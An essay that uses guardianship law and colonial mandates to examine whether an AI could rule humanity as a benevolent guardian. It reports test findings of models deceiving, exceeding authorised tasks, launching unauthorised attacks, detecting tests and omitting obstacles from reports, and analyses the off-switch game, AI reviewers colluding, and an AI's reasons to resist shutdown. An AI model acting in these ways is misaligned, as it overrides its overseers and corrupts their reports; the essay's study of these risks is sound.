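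Several of them do seem to hold. An AI could not work out from more facts alone how much comfort the living should give up for the safety of later generations. Conitzer points out that people might feel easier about leaving such questions to a superintelligent AI if there are moral facts for it to discover. Even then, they would have trouble confirming that it had discovered those facts or would act on them. However able an AI was, somebody would still have to choose it and be able to remove it.

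Dahl's point about learning applies even to a perfect ruler, who would deprive people of practice as much as a bad one would. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, raises a similar worry about AI and compares it directly with guardianship. He imagines a well-meaning AI that places the whole human race under a conservatorship. As the AI gets better at making decisions, people have more reason to leave decisions to it, and they gradually lose the skill. Anyone who insists on choosing for herself gets worse results. Krook's evidence that people lose skills comes largely from students who rely on chatbots, and it does not show that a whole civilisation would forget how to govern itself. But if that did happen, having a guardian would make people need one more each year, and the AI could cite their growing incapacity as proof that the original conservatorship order had been right.

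### Whether a kind master still dominates

Philip Pettit, whose account of group agents requires a group to have a voice, is better known for his account of freedom. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out his definition of domination, under which one person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere in certain of the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if she never does. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow and the slave will probably take care not to annoy him.

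Interference is different from domination. In one of Pettit's examples, an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Helen interferes with Ruth every day by locking up the heart tablets, but she cannot do whatever she likes, because Ruth can complain and a judge can overrule or remove Helen. Helen therefore dominates Ruth much less than the kind master dominates his slave, although she interferes far more. Supervision does a great deal to make guardianship compatible with freedom. A guardian whom no judge checked would dominate her ward however good she was, and an AI that people could not check would dominate them in the same way.

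Republicans, as supporters of this view of freedom call themselves, normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by giving a court more power or limiting an official's term. Rost argues that such reforms cannot remedy domination that comes from the gap in ability itself. People might keep a formal right to overrule the AI but be unable to exercise it.

Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anybody because they have no will of their own, and that they can reduce domination by leaving less to an official's mood. This is plausible for a program that applies a published rule to every loan application. Even then, Sparks and Jayaram say, customers must be able to challenge the decisions, or the program may simply carry out its maker's will. The argument is less plausible for an AI that would form its own plans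 about war and medicine. People would have to guess what such an AI was likely to do and adjust their lives to suit it, whether or not it had a will in the full sense.

A more serious reply is that domination matters less than what happens to people. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of the republican view, argue that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. If a master will almost certainly never interfere, his power takes away very little freedom. One can also set freedom aside and look at results. If an AI that nobody could check would save hundreds of thousands of children a year from dying of malaria, their parents might reasonably consider Pettit's complaint less urgent.

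Krook would disagree, since he assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. He points out that defenders of American slavery claimed that the slaves were happy. The example is a good reason not to take a ruler's word for how the ruled feel. But the slaves were not well off, so it cannot show how much autonomy is worth when the benefits are real. Ordinary guardianship also depends on the idea that protection from serious harm can sometimes justify a loss of autonomy, so anyone who accepts Helen's limited order has already accepted that idea.

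The reply about outcomes, which Rost regards as the best defence of AI government, has its own weakness, because somebody has to judge the outcomes. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people could judge an AI by its record without having to follow its reasoning. But a superintelligent AI could influence the figures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measured what people cared about. The parents could count the children who had malaria, but it would be much harder for them to tell whether life in general was going better than it would have without the AI.

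Domination also affects outcomes over time. If a loyal AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of being made disloyal by a faulty update or a dishonest owner, the chance that it will still be loyal after fifty years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. A court could replace a guardian who went wrong in year ten, but people who could not check the AI would have to live with it for the next forty years. So even someone who cares only about results has a strong reason to object to a power that nobody can check, however kind it is now.

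### How well current systems keep to their limits

Nobody has put an AI in charge of humanity yet, but developers already give AI systems limited authority and expect them to report how they used it, much as a court does with a guardian like Helen.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said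 it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its scope. A similar problem arises with human guardians. Ruth needs a guardian who will stay on hold with the bank but won't forge her signature to save time.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In simulated cybersecurity work, the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, caused no real harm, and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.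 OpenAI says its own evaluations show that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be correct, since a model can improve on most tests and get worse on one. A court would want to know about the worse result, just as it would want to know that a generally careful guardian regularly borrowed from her wards.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks. The blogger thezvi quotes several of the card's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model and a lighter version, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs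 of recognising when someone was testing it, which makes good test results harder to trust. Both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

These results come from a few models by one developer, and they don't rule out a future AI doing better. Leaving out an obstacle can be a serious fault, though it may sound minor in a system that writes software. If Ruth's pharmacy ran out of heart tablets for a fortnight and Helen left that out of her annual report, the judge would believe that Ruth had been taking them, even if every sentence in the report were true.

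## Reviewing the guardian and ending its authority

If Helen's annual report leaves out the fortnight when Ruth had no heart tablets, the court needs some other way to find out. The judge appointed Helen based on Ruth's condition that month and a guess about how Helen would behave. A year later, Ruth's condition could have changed or the guess could have proved wrong. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US National Institute of Justice, points out that most court cases end when the judge decides them, while a guardianship case has only begun when the judge appoints the guardian.

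### What each tool of review needs

The check on money starts with an inventory of what Ruth owned when Helen took over. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.530 Conservator's report and accounting* then requires whoever manages the money to account for property, receipts, payments and debts. Suppose Ruth starts the year with $90,000 and receives a pension of $26,000, and Helen reports spending $31,000, which should leave $85,000. If the bank statement shows $78,000, a clerk can see that $7,000 is missing. But if Helen adds an invented $7,000 roof repair to her accounts, they will match the bank statement, and nobody will find out unless someone calls the roofer or looks at the roof.

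Reports on Ruth's care have the same weakness. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.345 Guardian's report* requires the judge to check whether a report has enough information to show that Helen did her duty, and whether the guardianship should continue. The judge may also send a court visitor to interview Helen and Ruth. Once the judge approves a report, the law presumes that anything adequately disclosed in it is accurate, so a careless approval can make Helen's mistakes harder to challenge later.

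| Tool | What someone has to find out | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | What Ruth owned at the start | A judge can make Helen explain what is missing |
| Annual report | How Ruth is and what Helen did | A judge can question Helen or change her powers |
| Accounts | Whether the payments were real | A judge can order an examination of the estate |
| Bond | How much Helen took | An insurer pays Ruth and pursues Helen |
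| Visitor | How Ruth lives and what she says in private | Helen cannot refuse the visit, and a judge reads the result |
| Complaint | What Ruth or a neighbour noticed | Somebody has to investigate it |
| Removal | Whether Helen failed in her duties | Banks and doctors stop following her instructions |
| Restoration | Whether Ruth can decide again, alone or with help | Banks and doctors follow Ruth's instructions again |

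All of these tools depend on information that Helen does not control and on someone more powerful than Helen to act on it. That person has often never met her. In Washington, letters of office, the document that proves a guardian's authority, expire no more than 120 days after the next report is due. A bank clerk who sees that the letters have expired can turn Helen away without knowing anything else about the case.

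### How well courts watch guardians

*Guardianships* (2010), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office, shows what can happen when review of guardians fails. It examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. In Missouri, a former taxi driver embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man in the guardian's filthy basement, wearing an old knit shirt and a diaper. In Alaska, the managers of a private agency stole at least $454,000 from at least 78 wards over four years. The wards got only part of the money back, and nobody brought criminal charges.

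In the 20 cases GAO examined, courts had failed to screen the guardian adequately in 6 and failed to oversee the guardian in 12. In 11, courts and federal agencies had communicated badly or not at all about an abusive guardian. GAO's investigators also invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. Using these identities, they obtained certification as guardians, or met the requirements for it, in all four states they tried. But GAO chose states that did not check fingerprints or require long training courses, and cases that had already ended in a finding of wrongdoing, so its results show how review can fail but not how often guardians abuse their wards.

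Nobody knows how often that happens, or even how many American adults have a guardian. *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*, from the National Center on Elder Abuse, lists several estimates. The Associated Press reported 300,000 to 400,000 elderly people in 1987, and researchers for the state courts estimated 1.5 million adults in 2011 and 1.3 million open cases in 2016. Teaster and colleagues still considered the last figure the best available. When they surveyed state court offices, at least 14 states could readily count their cases, but none of the state experts said they could collect figures on confirmed abuse by guardians.

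The lack of a count would matter less if courts watched each case closely. Teaster and colleagues found that courts learn of possible abuse from guardians' reports, complaints, adult protective services and visitors, and that none of these sources is dependable. Guardians may not file their reports, and courts may not read them fully. Most states have no formal complaints process, and most have no visitor programme. Some judges also have an incentive to close cases quickly, even though the person under guardianship may live, and need care, for another twenty years.

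Even a guardian who wants to report honestly can have trouble doing so. *Seize the Data* (2024) compared each state's annual report form with the professional standards of the National Guardianship Association. Most states did not collect thorough information about the ward, the guardian or their relationship. Many forms had confusing questions and were written above the average American's reading level, although most guardians are not professionals.

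Many courts also lack the staff or expertise to confirm that guardians' accounts are accurate, according to *Beyond Guardianship*, by the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency. The Maine Monitor's *Maine's Part-Time Court* reports that ten of Maine's sixteen county probate courts answered a news organisation's survey, and some of them did not know whether the adults under guardianship were alive. Washington's statute requires a monitoring programme only if the legislature funds it.

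The Mental Welfare Commission's *Record number of Scots under guardianship orders, calls for urgent law reform* (2025) reports that 20,152 people in Scotland were under welfare guardianship, which covers personal and medical decisions, the most since the present law began. Courts granted 4,300 new orders in 2024-25. The Commission visited 351 people that year, fewer than one in fifty, and gave advice or took further action in half of those cases. Local authorities have a duty to supervise every welfare guardian, but of 184 people whose guardian was a relative or friend, only 68 per cent had a supervising officer when the Commission visited. Advice may concern something minor, so half the guardians were not necessarily doing badly, but the visits clearly found problems that paperwork had not fixed.

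Weak court review of guardians may still be better than none. Teaster and colleagues conclude from a systematic review of media accounts that financial exploitation is more likely to involve a misused power of attorney than a guardianship. An agent with a power of attorney does not normally report to a court. The comparison is only suggestive, since many more people sign powers of attorney than have guardians, and newspapers choose which cases to cover. But it should worry anyone who would rather appoint an AI through something like a power of attorney.

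### Why guardianships last

Every American state has a procedure for restoring a ward's rights, and NCD (2018) reported that people rarely use it. *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018) cites an American Bar Association study that found only 275 termination cases in four states over three years. *Adults under guardianship should have chance to regain rights, ABA says* (Financial Advisor) lists the states as Minnesota, Washington, Illinois and Kentucky, and reports that judges restored all of the person's financial rights nearly 70 per cent of the time.

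Nobody knows how many guardianships those states had, so there is no reliable restoration rate. If their share of the estimated 1.3 million guardianships matched their share of the population, they had about 120,000. The 275 cases would then be fewer than one a year for every 1,000 wards. Even if this rough figure is several times too low, restoration is rare.

Some of that is to be expected, because many wards have dementia or a severe lifelong disability and will always need someone to make certain decisions for them. People with strong cases are also the most likely to go to court, so the 70 per cent success rate would not hold if every ward did. But such a high rate suggests that some people who could win never reach a hearing.

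Ruth would have to know that she could ask the court to end the guardianship, and she would probably need a lawyer. Wood and Pogach counted twelve states that guaranteed her one. Lawyers may hesitate to act for her because a court has already found that she cannot make certain decisions, which may include hiring a lawyer. Helen might support her, and some guardians file the petition themselves. Others oppose it because they fear that someone will exploit the ward or because they have money at stake.

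Ruth might also have to prove that she had recovered. Under the uniform act, she needs only prima facie evidence, which is enough to support her claim if nobody rebuts it. Anyone who opposes her must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that she still needs a guardian. Wood and Pogach found only two states that followed this rule, while eight required clear and convincing evidence for restoration. Justice Jabar of Maine's highest court wrote an opinion in the case of L., a man who appealed after a probate judge denied his petition because he "failed to prove by clear and convincing evidence" that he no longer needed a guardian.

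Pollock and Rusciano, in *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases*, describe a less obvious obstacle. Some forms ask whether a person can manage the activities of daily living or needs to live in an institution, and treat a need for care as a reason to keep the guardian. But a woman who cannot dress herself may still know where she wants to live. Jamie Beck, a 27-year-old in Indiana, got her rights back by showing that she could make decisions with the help of supporters.

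Another of Wood and Pogach's cases is closer to what might happen with an AI. A woman in her thirties in Washington, DC, had a medical crisis and could not consent to life-saving treatment, so a relative became her guardian to consent for her. She survived and moved to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and seemed able to live in the community, but her guardian would not help her plan the move. She got her rights back long after the emergency had ended, and only with a lawyer and a court case.

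Some lawmakers want to stop guardianships from continuing by default. Arkansas now gives wards a right to a guardianship that encourages their independence, with the goal of ending the guardianship (Hurme, *Reviewing State Laws that Protect the Rights of Adults with a Guardian*, 2026). A bill that Senator Tammy Duckworth introduced in March 2026 would require a meaningful review every year and whenever the ward asks for one, according to the summary on congress.wiki (2026).

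So an outside court is necessary but not enough. In most of GAO's cases, the court was not monitoring the guardian. Yet county workers, prosecutors and judges ended the Missouri guardian's thefts and sent him to prison, which the man in the basement could not have done himself. Anyone who proposes an AI guardian for humanity therefore has to find a substitute for the court that works better than many real courts do. Each of the possible substitutes discussed below would do part of a court's job.

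### Human institutions that can still judge the AI

Legislatures, auditors, judges and journalists already review governments, and they could review an AI. Their reviews would work best soon after people gave the AI a limited job, such as scheduling vaccine production, because health ministries would still know how to do the work and could tell when the AI did it badly.

But this works only while people can still judge what the AI does, and its job is likely to grow. Suppose an audit office can examine 1,000 decisions a month. At first the AI makes 2,000, so the auditors check half of them. If the number of decisions doubles every year, after five years the AI makes 64,000 a month and the auditors check 1.6 per cent, about the share of wards that the Scottish Commission visits. The office could hire more auditors, but that would not help if the decisions had become too complicated for them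 to follow.

People could prepare for this by agreeing in advance when to stop. A treaty might forbid giving the AI any new task until auditors had worked through a sample of its old ones without its help. But legislators could repeal the rule after a few good years, and they would be most tempted to when the AI was performing best.

### AI systems that check one another

If people could no longer follow an AI's decisions, another AI might be able to review them. It could read every decision instead of a sample, and explain any mistake to people who would not have found it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a version of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and people who had not read the story chose between the answers. They chose correctly 88 per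 cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people without this help.

That is a large improvement, and it suggests that people can sometimes supervise a debate about something they do not know. But the questions had correct answers that anyone could have checked by reading the story. If two AIs disagreed about how much the living should give up for their descendants, their debate would not settle the question for the judge.

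The AIs might also fail to disagree when they should, either because similar systems miss the same mistakes or because each benefits from not reporting the other. If Helen and her sister audited each other's handling of their mother's money, they could catch each other's errors, but they could also agree to split the money between themselves and not report it.

An honest AI reviewer that can only report problems still depends on people being strong enough to remove the guardian. If the reviewer is strong enough to remove the guardian without their help, it could also take the guardian's place, and people would then need someone to review the reviewer. A judge who removes Helen has no such power over the whole society, because higher courts, legislators and voters can control the judge.

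### Authority that expires

Another substitute, based on Washington's letters of office, would be to end an AI's authority on a fixed date unless people renewed it. Nobody would then have to prove that the AI had done wrong or that humanity had recovered. This would reverse the usual position of a ward like L., who keeps his guardian if the evidence is uncertain. It would also force a review even when everybody was busy or afraid to complain.

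Renewal could easily become automatic, however, because it gets harder to manage without an AI the longer people rely on it. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has gone wrong, and that keeping it if it has would cost them 100 units of whatever they value. The expected cost of renewing is 10. Going back to human decisions costs 4 units in the first year and 2 more in each later year, as officials retire and offices close. In year *n*, people should let the authority lapse only if

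4 + 2(*n* − 1) < 10

which is true for the first three years. In the fourth year the two costs are equal, and after that it is rational to renew, although people trust the AI no more than they did at the start. By year twenty they would need to think there was more than a 42 per cent chance that it had gone wrong before they would end its authority. People could slow this down by paying to keep some offices staffed, but they would have to pay every year for something they hoped not to use.

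An expiry date also depends on other people respecting it. The bank clerk can turn Helen away because the bank controls the money. If the AI ran the banks, it could keep spending after its letters expired.

### A switch that people keep

The simplest substitute is a way to turn the AI off, which people can use without understanding its reasoning. If hospitals are filling up and nobody knows why, people can stop the AI first and investigate afterwards, just as a factory worker can press the emergency stop without knowing what is wrong with the machine.

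An AI might have reasons to prevent people from ending its authority. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses when an AI that wants to do what is good for people would leave its off switch enabled. If it is unsure what is good for them, their decision to switch it off is useful information, so it has a reason to let them decide. This reason weakens if the AI becomes surer of its own judgment or if people make mistakes.

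A simple example shows how. Suppose an AI is considering whether to close a river barrier. It thinks there is a probability *p* that this would be good for people, which it values at +10, and otherwise the result would be bad, at −10. If it closes the barrier without asking, it can expect

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

Now suppose it lets people stop it, and they make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether closing the barrier is good or bad. If they stop it, nothing happens and the value is zero. It can then expect

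10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

Letting people decide is better only if their chance of being wrong, *e*, is lower than the AI's, 1 − *p*. An AI that is 60 per cent sure should defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, but one that is 95 per cent sure should defer only to people who are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

Ending an AI guardian's authority is a particular problem for the benevolent-guardian argument, because an AI that accepted the argument's claims about humanity's poor judgment and its own good judgment would have little reason to let humanity switch it off during an important decision. Developers could try to build an AI that accepts being switched off whatever it believes, but nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system much more capable than people.

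Someone also has to control the switch that turns the AI off. A government with sole control of it could threaten everyone who depended on the AI. If ten governments all had to agree to use the switch, the AI could avoid being shut down by keeping just one of them happy. If any of the ten could use it alone, one reckless leader could shut down hospitals around the world that relied on the AI.

### Who reviews AI developers now

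Each of these substitutes would be easiest to set up before people depended on an AI to govern. By October 2026 there was some outside review of AI, but it covered the companies that build AI systems.

The European Commission's powers are the closest to a court's, because it can both collect information and act on it, as a judge can with Helen. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

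An Illinois law provides for audits of AI developers. An auditor is more like the court visitor, who may find that Ruth's fridge is empty but needs a judge to act on it.

Other arrangements depend on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice things that a company leaves out of its reports, but the company can also ask them to leave.

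On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Similarly, if Helen had promised to let an accountant see her mother's bank statements, Ruth would be better off, but Ruth could not make Helen keep the promise.

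These measures might catch a dangerous model before its developer releases it, which would be valuable. But they review companies, not a governing AI. The closest equivalent in guardianship would be an inspection of the agency that trained Helen. None of them makes anyone responsible for deciding whether an AI has too much authority over people, or for returning that authority to them. The Commission's power to recall a model comes closest to a power to remove a guardian. It works because the Commission's officials, and the courts and police behind them, can act without the AI's permission.

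### Why restoration would be harder for humanity

If Ruth recovers, she is the only one out of practice. Her bank has kept its records, her doctor can explain what has changed, and her neighbours know how to pay an electricity bill if she has forgotten. After a generation of AI stewardship, by contrast, the officials who used to negotiate treaties or plan for epidemics would have retired, and nobody would have trained their replacements.

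Britain had a small version of this problem when it left the European Union. European officials had negotiated its trade agreements since 1973, so when it voted to leave in 2016 it had very few experienced negotiators of its own. It recruited people from elsewhere, including Crawford Falconer, a former trade negotiator for New Zealand who became its chief trade negotiation adviser, but humanity would have no other country to recruit from if it had all relied on an AI steward.

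Regular practice could prevent some of the loss. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken the skills they would need in an emergency. Governments could likewise take back some decisions for a month each year. But pilots practise on quiet flights and in simulators, where mistakes do little harm, and it is harder to arrange safe, realistic practice for a war or an epidemic. People would also have to accept worse results during the practice months, and an AI that aimed only at good results would advise against the practice.

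Institutions need public acceptance as well as skill. A parliament that has decided nothing important for thirty years may still have its building and procedures, but people may no longer obey it or want to stand for election. Rival groups might each claim the right to take over from the AI. Ruth doesn't face this problem when Helen's authority ends, because everybody knows the money is Ruth's.

Someone would also have to decide that humanity was ready. A judge decides this for Ruth, and Helen can only give her opinion, because guardians sometimes have their own reasons to continue. An AI guardian might be the only one with enough information to assess humanity, but its own authority would depend on the result. If people certified their own recovery, they would be doing what a court had said they could not be trusted to do.

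There would also be little evidence to assess. Judges often look at how a ward handles the decisions she still makes, and a limited guardianship order leaves her many of them. If the AI made all of humanity's largest decisions, people would have no recent record of making them. Good results under the AI would not show how well people would do alone, and the longer those results lasted, the more reckless it would seem to end the AI's authority.

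The uniform act's rule on restoration would help, because it gives Ruth the benefit of the doubt. If the same rule applied to an AI steward, people would need only some evidence that they could govern themselves, and the AI would have to prove that they could not. But the rule depends on a judge who can reject the AI's proof. Without such a judge, the rule would protect people only if the AI had to hand back its authority whenever they asked, even when it was sure they were making a mistake.

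## Checking the argument against groups that were made wards

When humanity and an AI replace Ruth and Helen, the ward becomes a group and the guardian is no longer human. Governments have already made wards of conquered territories, Native American nations and two mortgage companies, with human officials as guardians, and called the arrangement guardianship, trusteeship or conservatorship. These cases show some of what happens when the ward is a group and the guardian is still human.

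| Wards | Outside reviewer | Who judged whether they were ready | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territories under the League of Nations and later the United Nations | An international body that could criticise but not compel | Mainly the governing powers, until the UN General Assembly rejected the question in 1960 | Independence, or a link with another state, the last in 1994 |
| Native nations in the United States | None, only the guardian's own courts | Congress and federal officials | It has not ended, though tribes now run many of their own affairs |
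| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | None that could stop the guardian, though courts could award damages | The guardian | It had not ended by November 2026 |

### Mandates and trust territories

After the First World War, the victors had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, the clause they agreed on, describes the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. "Advanced nations" would govern them as a "sacred trust of civilization". Each governing power held a mandate from the League, the forerunner of the UN, and had to report to the League every year.

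The victors sorted the territories into three classes. They treated former Ottoman lands such as Iraq and Syria as nearly ready for independence and took fuller control of most of the African territories. South West Africa and several Pacific islands got the least protection, since the power in charge could govern them as part of its own country. Parker (2003), in *The Ultimate Intervention*, counts fourteen mandates with some 20 million inhabitants. According to Parker, Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, said privately that he had failed to get the freehold of New Guinea but had at least got a 999-year lease.

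Nobody had examined whether these 20 million people could govern themselves. An influential early plan by the South African statesman Jan Smuts proposed mandates for former Austrian, Russian and Turkish lands. Smuts thought the people of Germany's colonies were "barbarians", fit only for annexation. President Wilson's version, which prevailed, applied mandates only outside Europe. So within a few months, some Europeans stopped being prospective wards and millions of Africans became wards, although neither group had changed. People in neighbouring British and French colonies did not become wards of the League, because their rulers had won the war.

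The League's Permanent Mandates Commission read the annual reports but could do little else, according to *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, The Nation's review of Susan Pedersen's history *The Guardians*. The governing powers refused to let it inspect the territories. Inhabitants could petition it only through the government they were complaining about, and many petitions never arrived. Petitions also could not challenge the mandate itself or the assumption that the inhabitants were incapable of ruling themselves. About 8,000 of an estimated 8,500 Samoan men petitioned for freedom from New Zealand, and the Commission dismissed their petition without considering it. Under the same rules, Ruth could complain about Helen only by handing Helen the letter, and could never tell the judge that she had recovered.

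Pedersen's history does not treat the Commission as a complete sham. It upheld about one petition in ten, and it insisted that no governing power could annex its mandate. When Belgium tried in 1925 to merge the administration of Ruanda-Urundi with that of the Congo, the Commission got the League's Council to criticise the plan. But it could not enforce its views. In 1922 South Africa bombed the villages of the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa who were protesting about forced labour and lost land. The Commission criticised South Africa, but little changed there. When Japan left the League in 1933, it kept the islands it governed under mandate.

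Forji Amin (2026), in *From Colonizers to Guardians*, concludes that in Africa the mandates gave colonial rule a legal and humanitarian appearance without changing much of its substance. He grants that the League provided for supervision. The European powers that divided Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 had also promised to look after its inhabitants, but they left each colonial government to hold itself to that promise.

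Someone also had to decide when a territory could "stand alone". In 1931 the Commission set the conditions, which required a settled government that could run essential services, keep order, fund itself, administer equal justice and defend its independence. Belgium, one of the governing powers, would have failed the last condition itself, because it had lost almost all its territory to Germany in 1914 and recovered it only with its allies' help.

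Iraq passed the League of Nations' test for release from its mandate in 1932, with Britain's support. According to The Nation, the main effect was to end the League's supervision, because Britain kept control of Iraq's defence and of the company with exclusive rights to look for its oil. Syria was under the same class of mandate, but French troops did not leave until 1946.

### South West Africa and the last trusteeship

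After the League collapsed, South Africa extended its racial laws to South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate still bound South Africa. The court said this meant South Africa had to report to the UN and could not change the territory's status by itself, but South Africa did not comply.

Only states can bring cases to the Court, so the people of the territory could not sue. Ethiopia and Liberia sued instead. In 1966 the judges split evenly, and the president used his casting vote to decide that the two countries had no legal interest in the matter. Under the uniform act, by contrast, a neighbour who cares about Ruth's welfare can petition a court.

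The General Assembly voted to end the mandate later that year, and in 1971 the Court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal. The judges interpreted "sacred trust" in light of the law of their own time, under which the territory had a right to independence. Namibia's independence took a war and came only in 1990, forty years after the Court's first opinion.

The UN placed most of the other remaining mandates under a new trusteeship system with better safeguards. The UN Charter made self-government or independence the goal, and a Trusteeship Council could receive petitions directly and send missions to see how people lived. In Italian-run Somaliland, the General Assembly also set a ten-year limit, so independence did not depend on anyone proving that the Somalis were ready. The territory became independent in 1960, slightly early.

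Parker counts eleven territories that passed through the system. He thinks it worked well enough for the UN to revive it for failed states. The last trusteeship, over the Pacific islands of Palau, ended only in 1994. The United States, which governed Palau, wanted military rights there, but Palau's constitution restricted nuclear weapons and required three-quarters of voters to approve any exception. Repeated votes fell short of that threshold. The agreement passed in 1993, after Palauans amended their constitution to require only a simple majority. Even under the better system, the guardian would not leave until it had protected its own interests.

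### Why the UN stopped asking whether peoples were ready

By 1960 many former colonies had joined the UN and could vote on how it treated the remaining colonies. Forty-three African and Asian states proposed General Assembly Resolution 1514, the United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. Its third paragraph declares that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Another calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers, without conditions, to the people of territories that were not yet independent. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 14 December by 89 votes to 0. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France and the United States.

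The governing powers had argued for gradual change. Britain pointed out that fourteen of its territories had fewer than 100,000 people, who needed to think carefully about their future. Australia and New Zealand agreed with Britain that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase, and Australia cited the great physical difficulties of eastern New Guinea. The Assembly refused to make independence depend on passing a test, but it gave some weight to practical problems when it rejected a Soviet amendment that would have required independence everywhere by the end of 1961.

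One good reason for refusing was that the guardian largely controlled whether the ward would pass. Valentine Dannevig, a Norwegian member of the Mandates Commission, spent years pressing the governing powers to educate the inhabitants. South Africa spent little on schools in South West Africa, and 90 per cent of that went to white people. If a territory needed enough educated people before it could become independent, South Africa could prolong its own authority by failing to educate the inhabitants.

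The rule could do harm. Belgium had let the Congo become independent that June with fewer than thirty Congolese university graduates. The army mutinied within days, and the country was in crisis while the Assembly debated. Defenders of gradual change could say that a few more years of preparation would have saved lives. But Belgium had neglected that preparation during more than fifty years of colonial rule, and anyone who wanted it to stay longer had to explain why it would start now.

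Resolution 1514 separates a people's right to decide from its ability to decide well. The UN disability committee wants to do roughly the same for individuals. Most governments accept this separation for peoples but reject it for individuals, so they have abandoned guardianship over Samoa but kept it for someone like Ruth.

This may be consistent, because a population contains many people who can run a hospital or read a budget even if its government is inexperienced, while no other part of Ruth can take over when she forgets her tablets. But it is a serious problem for the benevolent-guardian argument, which depends on guardianship meaning the same thing for a group as for an individual. The resolution concerns foreign rule and was not written with machines in mind, so it does not settle what an AI may do. A defender of AI stewardship would still have to explain why unreadiness justifies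 ruling all of humanity when it does not justify ruling Samoa.

### Native nations and their guardian's courts

The Cherokee Nation had a written constitution and its own newspaper when it went to the US Supreme Court in 1831. Georgia had passed laws to control Cherokee territory after prospectors found gold there. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall concluded that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation", not a foreign state, and so could not bring the case directly to the Court. He added that their relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. A judge must hear evidence about Ruth's abilities before giving her a guardian, but Marshall likened the Cherokee to wards in passing, while deciding whether they could sue.

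Davis (2023), in *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*, explains that the Cherokee had instead relied on treaties in which the United States promised to protect them. Some small European states had similar treaties with stronger neighbours and still governed themselves. The Court accepted this argument the following year in *Worcester v. Georgia* and held that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory. The federal government removed the Cherokee from their homeland anyway, and thousands died. The judges were independent enough to rule for the ward, but they could not make the rest of the government protect it.

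Being wards also put the tribes' money at risk. Under the treaties that removed Native nations from the south-east, the United States held their assets in trust and invested them in banks, canals and railways. Davis describes how a speculator could borrow certificates backed by Native money and use them to buy Native land.

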